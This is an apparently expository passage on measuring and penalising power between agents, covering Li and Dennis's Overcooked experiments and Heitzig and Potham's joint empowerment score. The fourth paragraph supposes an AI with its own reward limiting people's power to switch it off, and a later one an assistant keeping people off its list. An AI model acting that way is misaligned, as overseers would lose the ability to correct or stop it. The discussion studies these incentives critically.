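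$$\text{power}(i,j\mid s)=U_i(s;\pi)-\min_{a_j}U_i(s;\,a_j,\pi).$$

U_i is the reward agent i can expect to collect from state s. In the first term, all agents follow their usual policies π. In the second, agent j takes action a_j once and then returns to its usual policy. Li and Dennis subtract λ times this power from agent i's reward at every step, which gives agent i a reason to avoid relying too much on others.

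Suppose Ana can build furniture with Ben for a payoff of 3 or alone for a payoff of 2. If they work together, Ben could ruin the job and leave her with nothing. If she subtracts this possible loss of 3, weighted by λ, working together is worth 3 − 3λ to her, so she works alone if λ is above one third. She would make the same choice if she believed that a saboteur would replace Ben with probability λ. Li and Dennis use this equivalence to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium in which each agent balances reward against exposure to the others.

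One test of the idea used a version of Overcooked with a shared pot nearby and a private pot further away for each cook. Using the shared pot saves time but lets the other cook spoil the soup. With the penalty set at λ = 0.25, the cooks earned 94.4 points instead of 104.9, and each cook's power over the other fell by about 60%. In a second version, mixing the wrong ingredients caused an explosion that took away 100,000 points. The penalty again reduced the reward by about a tenth, and it cut each cook's power over the other from well over 100,000 points to less than 150.

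In all these cooking experiments, the agents shared a reward. If their interests differed, Ana would have a reason to limit Ben's power over her, but not her own power over him. An AI with its own task reward would have the same reason to limit people's power over it, including their power to switch it off. To protect people, the penalty would have to measure the AI's power over their payoffs, which requires knowing those payoffs.

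The measure also covers only a single step of sabotage, so it can understate the harm an agent could do by misbehaving repeatedly. When there are more than two agents, Li and Dennis average the power that the others have over each one. If one of Ben's 100 colleagues could lower his score by 100 points and the rest could do nothing, the average would be 1 point. Li and Dennis leave open whether an average is the right choice.

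### Who counts, and for how much

Every rule that combines people's influence needs a list of people. Yang and colleagues point out that joint empowerment also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic as the number of bystanders grows.

Another problem with Heitzig and Potham's score is that each extra person lowers it, however powerful they are. If Ana is alone and can use four rooms, the score is 2. If Ben arrives and can also use all four, it drops to 1, although Ana has lost nothing. Their model keeps the list of people fixed, but an assistant that could influence who was on it would have a reason to keep people off. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind in very large settings, along with disputes about who counts as human.

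The list of possible goals matters as much as the list of people. Suppose each room has four desks, and every desk counts as a separate goal for Ana but not for Ben. With ξ = 1, the best place for the box in the building without the niche is now Ana's end, which confines her to one room, because the four desks in that room count for as much as Ben's four rooms. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals may come in many more variations than others. One of their remedies is to count every possible state of the world as a goal, but then the result depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

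Treating everyone alike is also a choice, since Ana may have paid for the assistant or need it more. With a plain sum, giving her influence even slightly more weight than Ben's sends the box to his end. With the sum of fractions, if Ana's fraction counts w times as much as Ben's, the box stays in the middle for any w between one half and 2. A designer could use this range to give the user some priority without shutting the bystander in. But somebody still has to choose w, and any value other than 1 violates the condition that it doesn't matter who has the power.

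### Should influence be equal?

Suppose Ana cleans all four rooms that the corridor can open to her, while Ben spends all day in his office. Moving the box from his end to the middle raises Heitzig and Potham's score, but it stops Ana from doing her job and gives Ben a room he doesn't want. An assistant that ignores people's goals can't detect this. The argument for the move is that Ben may want something different next week and shouldn't have to ask Ana's assistant for permission.

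Some unequal influence is deliberate. A nurse has more control over a medicine cabinet than a visitor, and most visitors would want it that way. Heitzig and Potham's score could justify this if giving the visitor access would reduce patients' power enough. But the score gives no weight to the nurse's training or responsibility as such, and it depends entirely on how well the assistant predicts what each person would do with access to the cabinet.

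Influence can also become unequal when some people have more or better assistants than others. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish between whether people have access to AI agents, how good those agents are, and how many each person can run. They argue that agents could deepen existing divides or reduce them. If Ana has ten assistants and Ben has none, a rule that stops hers from blocking his door lets him leave the office, but he still has no assistant to negotiate, search or book rooms for him.
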